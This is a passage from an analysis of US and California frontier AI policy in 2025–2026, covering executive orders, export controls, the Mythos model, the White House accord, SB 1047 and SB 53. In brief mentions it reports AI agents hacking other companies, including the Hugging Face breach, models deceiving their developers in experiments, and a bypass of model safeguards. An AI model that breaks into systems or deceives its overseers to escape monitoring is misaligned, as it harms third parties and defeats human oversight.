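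The renamed institute reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match Trump's priorities. The government therefore kept voluntary testing after losing the mandatory reports.

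Trump also left in place the power to demand information under the Defense Production Act, and the 2012 order that delegated this power to the Commerce Department. A later president could bring back the reports by ordering another survey, without a new law from Congress.

### How long executive orders usually last

Presidents have left most executive orders in force, despite the orders' reputation for being short-lived. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts and what shortens its life. An order's duration depended on both its fixed features and the changing political climate. Orders were less likely to be revoked if they had strong statutory authority, if the sitting president's views were close to the issuer's, and if the issuer had faced a Congress controlled by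 the other party. Thrower explains the last finding by arguing that presidents write more moderate orders when Congress might retaliate.

Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive action that lasts* (2024) repeated Thrower's analysis and extended it to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, 74 percent had never been revoked. Revocation is often less hostile than it sounds, since presidents of the issuer's own party carried out most of it, and in 29 percent of cases the president who signed the order also revoked it.

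Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in orders whose results are hard to undo, such as selling land, moving an office or declassifying a secret. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest. They estimated that an order had, on average, an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. A successor from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and signing the order while one party controlled both Congress and the presidency raised it by about 3 points. Hard-to-undo results lowered it by 6.6 points.

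These figures would not have predicted the revocation of Biden's order. Adding 4.5 points to the average puts the chance of revocation at no more than about 16 percent, and Biden signed the order under divided government, which should have lowered the chance slightly. But the estimates describe an average order, including many that no party leader cares about, and few orders prompt the other party to promise repeal in its platform, as Biden's did. Neither study covers Biden's orders, so neither can show whether revocation has become more common since the periods they cover.

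The estimates also have weaknesses. Lowande and Poznansky found that the results of survival models depended on how researchers set them up, which is a reason for caution about Thrower's results too. They classified orders by their text and assumed that agencies carried them out. For 63 percent of the orders, they relied on computer searches for particular phrases, without anyone reading the orders.

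### Why some orders outlast their opponents

Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, suggests that orders can appear more fragile than laws even if their legal form makes no difference, because their supporters are weaker. Strong groups get a law from Congress, while weak ones settle for an order from a friendly president. That difference in strength persists when an opponent takes office, so the order falls and the law survives.

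Foster expresses this in a formal model. Policy is a point x on a line, with the existing policy at 0 and the order's supporters wanting to move it left, to negative numbers. Congress's satisfaction with a policy is:

−(x − (c + k_R − k_L))²

Here c is the policy Congress would prefer without any lobbying, and k_R and k_L are what the groups on the right and left spend on influence. With lobbying, Congress's preferred x is c + k_R − k_L, so each extra unit the left spends moves it one unit left. The president can also change policy alone, but only up to a fixed distance from the existing policy.

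Suppose that Congress's preferred policy without lobbying, c, is 2 and the president can move policy by at most 1. If the left outspends the right by 4, Congress prefers 2 − 4 = −2 and passes a law there. If the left outspends the right by only 1, Congress prefers +1 and will not help the left, so the president issues an order at −1. The next president also starts with a preference of 2 and responds to lobbying in the same way, so keeping the policy at −1 now requires the left to outspend the right by 3. The next president revokes the order unless it has given its supporters at least 2 more units to spend.

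Foster uses federal cannabis policy as an example of an order that strengthened its supporters. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to prioritize cases against people who followed state cannabis laws. A legal industry then grew up, created jobs and tax revenue, and began to lobby. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the instructions in January 2018. In response, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, blocked about 20 Justice Department nominees until the administration promised to leave his state's industry alone. Two years after the rescission, the department had not visibly resumed enforcement.

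The reporting duty created no comparable industry. It took up time at a small number of companies and benefited officials who had to keep the reports secret, so voters and other companies had little reason to defend it. It also produced little that was hard to undo. Officials kept the knowledge they had gained, but it lost value with each new generation of models. The bureau had not finished the quarterly rule, and hardly any models had reached the threshold, so companies had not yet built their operations around reporting.

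The AI Safety Institute's survival fits Foster's theory, since companies valued the institute and lobbied for it. It also fits a purely legal explanation, because revoking the order did not abolish the institute. Foster accepts that legal factors may also make laws harder to reverse. Foster's single cannabis case, chosen to illustrate the model, cannot show how much each factor usually matters.

### A regulation that took longer to remove

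Trump also inherited the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department had published on January 15, 2025, five days before he took office. It controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights, so it was not a reporting rule, but it allows a comparison between an executive order and a formal regulation. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy none. The rule also restricted where companies could send or store the weights of models above a compute threshold, unless those weights were already public.

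In April, seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement was only a press release, and a formal rescission took another 18 months.

The bureau sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

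In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined whether the department could suspend a regulation by press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The Diffusion rule was therefore still legally in effect a year after the government stopped enforcing it.

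The department finally rescinded it through a new regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the regulation replaced the worldwide license requirement with narrower controls and removed the restriction on model weights. It also added limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad.

| | Executive Order 14110 | AI Diffusion rule |
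|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential order | Published regulation |
| First step against it | Revocation on January 20, 2025 | Press release on May 13, 2025 |
| Formal end | Same day | November 19, 2026 |
| Time from Trump's inauguration to formal end | Hours | 22 months |
| Replacement | None | New export controls |

The 22-month delay arose partly because the department wanted a replacement for the old rule and officials could not agree on one. The department could have rescinded the rule much earlier by the procedure it used in November, when the regulation took effect on the day of publication and comments were accepted afterwards. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that even the final announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the regulation, which the firm took as a sign of this disagreement.

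The regulation's legal form kept it formally in effect for longer but gave it little force. Before companies' duties under it began, the government had told them to ignore it. They still faced some legal uncertainty, since a later official might have decided to enforce it.

Finishing the quarterly reporting rule would probably not have changed the outcome much. Trump would have had to rescind it separately, or ask the new Republican Congress to overturn it by simple majority, which the Congressional Review Act allows for recent regulations. In the meantime, companies would still have had to send the bureau short quarterly notices. But they would have had to give details only when the bureau asked for them, so officials could have stopped most of the reporting by not asking.

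## The Trump administration's return to model testing in 2026

By the spring of 2026, a little over a year after Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, officials in his administration were drafting an order on government review of new AI models. Trump still disliked regulation. The change began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the fear that attackers would soon have a similar model.

### Mythos and the CAISI agreements

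In April a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations early access through Project Glasswing so they could prepare their defenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, Mint reported.

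On April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The administration had no published procedure for reviewing models at the time, and it was also on bad terms with Anthropic. In February, after a dispute over guardrails on the company's models in classified military systems, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which barred defense contractors from using its technology.

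On May 5, CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The number of evaluations suggests that testing had become routine, but NIST did not disclose whether any result had changed or delayed a release.

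### The order Trump cancelled

Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory. The draft that leaked in May made review voluntary. It gave the government up to 90 days of access to models before their release, while technology companies wanted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

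The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead.

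Some technology executives also opposed the order, and Trump had not really wanted to regulate AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But White House staff had believed Sacks supported it. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were surprised and unhappy, Mint reported, after a White House team had spent months negotiating the text. Trump's wider coalition was also divided. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory.

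Because an executive order depends on the president alone, one person who reaches the president at the right moment can stop it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft order's benefits outweighed its serious drawbacks. A company that took part would release its model later than a rival that did not. CAISI might lack the staff for 90-day reviews, since developers had recently released six models within three months. Officials who helped choose a model's first users could also favor some companies over others. Yet they argued that if the order were cancelled, officials would still seek access to new models, privately and on terms that varied from case to case. Tech Policy Press similarly argued that the administration was building its testing system whether or not Trump signed anything.

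### What the June order says

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. A source told Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, that a meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials the day before had helped push it through. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight.

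Sacks nevertheless praised the signed order for ruling out a licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), although that disclaimer was already in the May draft. The shorter review period addressed one industry complaint, but it was a modest change to a document Trump had just called a threat to America's lead. Pressure from the cabinet therefore probably mattered more than the redrafting.

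The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses no compute threshold. It covers models with advanced "cyber capabilities", as measured by a classified benchmark. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

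The text does not specify which agency would test a covered model. It refers only to access for "the Federal Government" and does not name CAISI, whose parent body, NIST, has a consulting role. Developers can choose whether to offer access, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The NSA would struggle, though, to assess an unreleased model if its developer refused to share it.

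Under the text, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release, but the public might get the model much later than these partners. The government would also help choose the partners. An analysis in Just Security argues that this could give officials lasting influence over who gets the best models, but only while companies cooperate.

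The government cannot block a release under the order, because developers do not have to submit a model or wait for approval. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and section 3(c) bars reading the provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also welcomed it, but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

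### An unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller developers did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

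The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret that month.

### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

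| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly those trained with over 10^26 operations | Those above a classified benchmark of hacking ability |
| Developer's duty | Report training plans, security and any test results | None; may offer the government access |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Main authority | Commerce Department | NSA, with the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency |
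| Information obtained | Plans, large computing clusters and companies' own test results | What officials learn by examining a model before its release to partners |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Under the June order, officials can learn more about a single model because they can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's results. But they learn less about the industry, because developers that don't participate don't have to provide any information, and nobody has to report a training run or a large cluster.

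The two orders also differ in timing. Biden's order required reports on models companies were still planning or training, while the access period in the June order depends on a planned release. A developer may ask earlier whether an unfinished model would be covered, but a model it keeps for its own use might never be reviewed. This gap matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased.

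### Export controls against Fable and Mythos

Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, when it told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

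The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one that covered all foreigners everywhere. They were concerned about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models shared it. Because the department gave no public explanation, some observers suspected that it was singling Anthropic out after the Pentagon dispute.

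Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. For 18 days, an export law had kept two models off markets in the US and abroad, which the June order could not do. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 model releases for the research group GovAI, suggests that US security concerns may now restrict European access to frontier models more than regulation does.

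### The White House accord

On September 29, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing in May.

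The accord calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

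These controls apply during training, earlier than the access in the June order. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government a model to test. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the accord as a step away from the government scrutiny Trump ordered in June.

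The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he had just told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days, or until February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

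The charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that agencies could make under existing powers. Its members include Wiles and Bessent, and Sacks takes part from outside the government. Both sides of the May dispute were therefore represented, though their views had moved closer. In early October Bessent described prominent AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist, and said that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

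On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make it easier to see whether a company is following the accord, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is still nonbinding.

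### Security revival or a way to avoid rules

The sequence of events suggests that security concerns revived a policy Trump had abandoned. His administration took little interest in reviewing models until Mythos appeared, and the June order covers only the kind of danger that Mythos drew attention to. The export controls show that officials would also restrict a leading American product when they considered it unsafe. Federal policy could therefore move back toward oversight without a change of government.

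But the revival was partial. CAISI had never stopped testing, and the Commerce Department did not use its remaining power to demand reports. Concern about Mythos led the administration to request access, but not to impose a standing requirement.

The alternative explanation is that voluntary arrangements served to keep binding rules away. The accord fits this explanation well, since Trump signed it while lawmakers were discussing mandatory safeguards, and it puts off legislation to an unspecified date. It also calls for audits that several companies had already said they wanted, or that Illinois would soon require. The timing alone does not prove a motive, because the same incidents alarmed both Congress and the White House.

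The June order is harder to explain this way. Sacks, the best-known opponent of binding rules in Trump's circle, tried to stop it because he feared that voluntary review would lead to licensing. The administration then kept the framework secret, although a measure meant to reassure the public would work better if people could read it. Security better explains the June order. Avoidance is more plausible for September, when officials responded to further incidents by asking companies to supervise themselves.

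The accord's deadlines offer a modest test of the administration's motives. If security is still its main concern, it should react when a signatory has no auditor by the end of December, perhaps by supporting a legal duty. If it does nothing, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

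## California from a vetoed bill to a safety law

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The two bills had the same sponsor, and the same party held the legislature's majority both years. Comparing the two decisions therefore helps separate the effect of a bill's content from the effect of who holds power.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties, chemical or biological weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered only the largest and most expensive models. As Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes the final text, a developer would have had to:

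- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, give it to the attorney general and review it every year
- assess each model before using or releasing it, and add suitable safeguards
- take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm
- keep the ability to shut down completely any model it controlled
- hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance

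Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, and owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might train a covered model.

The duty of reasonable care required more than the paperwork. Courts use this standard in negligence cases to decide whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken. A developer could therefore have published a protocol, followed it, and still lost in court because the protocol was inadequate. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described the duty as a form of liability for developers.

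Earlier, stricter drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which is closer to a guarantee than "reasonable care" is. They also created a state office to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications, and set criminal penalties for perjury. Legislators removed all of this, gave enforcement to the attorney general and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for some of the changes and then gave the bill measured support.

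Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. They and their trade associations argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, and OpenAI added that weapons risks were a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that few people would build on an openly available model if its developer might have to switch it off. Wiener responded by amending the bill to limit the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, which Bengio called "a bare minimum for effective regulation".

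The bill also divided Newsom's own party. State senators had approved an early version 32 to 1, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, but Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two of California's most senior Democrats in Congress, criticized the bill. Lofgren said the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such requirements.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols were necessary. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although small specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical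 trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

Newsom left room for a later bill. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, and cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The state's Chamber of Commerce shared the concern about California's industry, saying in a statement thanking Newsom that the bill would have put the state's position as the global hub of innovation at risk. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

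California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not done so for more than four decades. In practice the governor's veto is final, so a sponsor has to write a bill the governor will sign.

### The expert working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a group of experts: Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on June 17, 2025. It set out principles that legislators could use but did not endorse or reject any bill.

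They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and others would be able to check it. To support this checking, they recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving legal safe harbors to outside evaluators, who might otherwise risk a lawsuit for probing a company's model. They also proposed a system for reporting harms after release, much as doctors report the side effects of medicines.

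Their view of evidence mattered as much as these proposals. Newsom's demand for an empirical basis could have meant waiting until AI had hurt people. Bommasani and colleagues also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, so legislators could act on a danger before it caused harm.

They also argued that the danger had grown since the veto. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* lists some of their examples, including OpenAI's o3 model, which reportedly outperformed 94 percent of virologists on one test, and experiments in which models deceived their developers. They warned that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". Public opinion was less clear. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that the group cited, 48 percent felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent optimistic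 or excited.

### SB 53 and what it left out

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, five months before the final report, and revised it as the group's advice emerged. The Senate first passed it 37–0 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version on September 12, apparently with 59 votes for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate accepted the amendments 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

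The table compares the two final texts.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published protocol, reviewed yearly | Published framework, reviewed yearly, which the company must follow | Kept |
| Risk assessment | Before using or releasing a model | Under the company's own framework, with a published summary at release | Kept, mainly as disclosure |
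| Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | None | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | Company discloses how far outsiders took part | Dropped |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Narrowed |
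| Report on each new model's uses and limits | None | Required | New |
| Regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | None | Confidential, normally every three months | New |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if legislators fund it | Kept |

Only developers with large revenues must produce the safety framework and the risk summaries, while smaller ones above the compute threshold publish a basic report. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stops cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules.

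Legislators made many of the cuts late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists more than a dozen changes "to address opposition concerns". One removed an audit duty that would have begun in 2030. Others took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

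The fine applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the grounds as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and making false statements about compliance. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, just large enough to owe the heavier duties, one maximum fine would be 0.2 percent of revenue, and harm to its reputation may matter more.

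Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for whistleblower protection. SB 53 may not protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

SB 53 did not resolve most of the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still selects models by computing power, regardless of the setting in which people use them, and its added revenue test makes it even less likely to cover the small, specialized models he had warned about. If his objection to thresholds had been decisive, he would presumably have vetoed SB 53 too. But he had also complained of "stringent standards", and SB 53 contains hardly any, since each company writes its own. The lighter requirements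 therefore explain his change of mind better than any improvement in how the bill selects models.

The expert report made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53 because it supplied the scientific basis he had asked for, and Li's role made it hard to dismiss as the work of SB 1047's supporters. The report's influence explains the bill's outline well, particularly the incident reports and published frameworks, but not the cuts. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation, yet legislators removed the audit duty, and SB 53 has no safe harbor for outside evaluators.

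Company positions changed less than the outcome suggests. Anthropic moved from measured support for SB 1047 to support for SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce, which had welcomed the veto, opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", as did the trade associations TechNet and CCIA. The committee named no individual AI developer among the opponents, though it warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. SB 53 was a milder bill and drew milder opposition. OpenAI and Google had asked the federal government that spring for voluntary federal rules or for preemption of state laws, so they had hardly come to favor state regulation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

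Federal policy had changed more. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Biden's reporting order was in force, and Newsom could point to federal work in progress. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order, and Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Congress had passed no such framework in 2024 either, so the difference was that the president had withdrawn from the subject.

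One pair of bills cannot show how much each cause contributed, and the causes affected one another. For example, the expert report helped Wiener choose a lighter approach, which softened the opposition.

California's example shows that a government can reject a frontier AI bill and later adopt one without a change of government, although the change of administration in Washington may have helped by removing the federal rule. The reversal was also mild, since Newsom had promised in 2024 to work on another bill, and the one he signed required much less than the one he vetoed.

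### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that in February the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, and companies had to use contact details on its website. The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's first anonymized summary is not due until January 1, 2027.

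The law's first serious test was the Hugging Face breach in July, which it did not cover. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from other causes counts if a catastrophic risk has materialized, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

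Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the omission a mistake. It may also have been a concession made to get the bill passed. The committee's list of concessions includes limiting some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm", so an earlier draft might have required a report.

The state turned to older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the breach "one of 80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified. His office also said that OpenAI had not answered its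 detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state was still trying to find out what had happened ten months after its transparency law took effect.

The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led and wrote with twelve others. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma", much like the one Collingridge described, by producing evidence for later laws. The paper still considers several basic choices open after a year, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls on California to increase its supply of capable evaluators, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems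 that automate AI research.

Their study is mainly a guide for the officials who apply the law, so it offers limited evidence on whether the law has made companies safer. Some of its writers are also insiders. Cuéllar co-led the 2025 working group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties make their criticism of the law's gaps more persuasive, since they had little motive to exaggerate them, but their judgment that the basic approach is sound needs outside confirmation.

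### Rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register. They may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject being audited at the company in the past 12 months. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a higher, optional tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

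Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that fears lawsuits might pay for an audit to show that it was careful, but others can ignore the system.

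McNerney's bill had also shrunk in the legislature. The version analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) for a July 1 hearing would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for audits. The final law has an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, approve verification organizations. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because they would add a separate California system to national and international standards. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and its compulsory audits, supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

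The July hearing took place ten days before the Hugging Face breach, so the summer's incidents did not prompt the two bills, though they may have helped them at the end.

### The return of the kill switch

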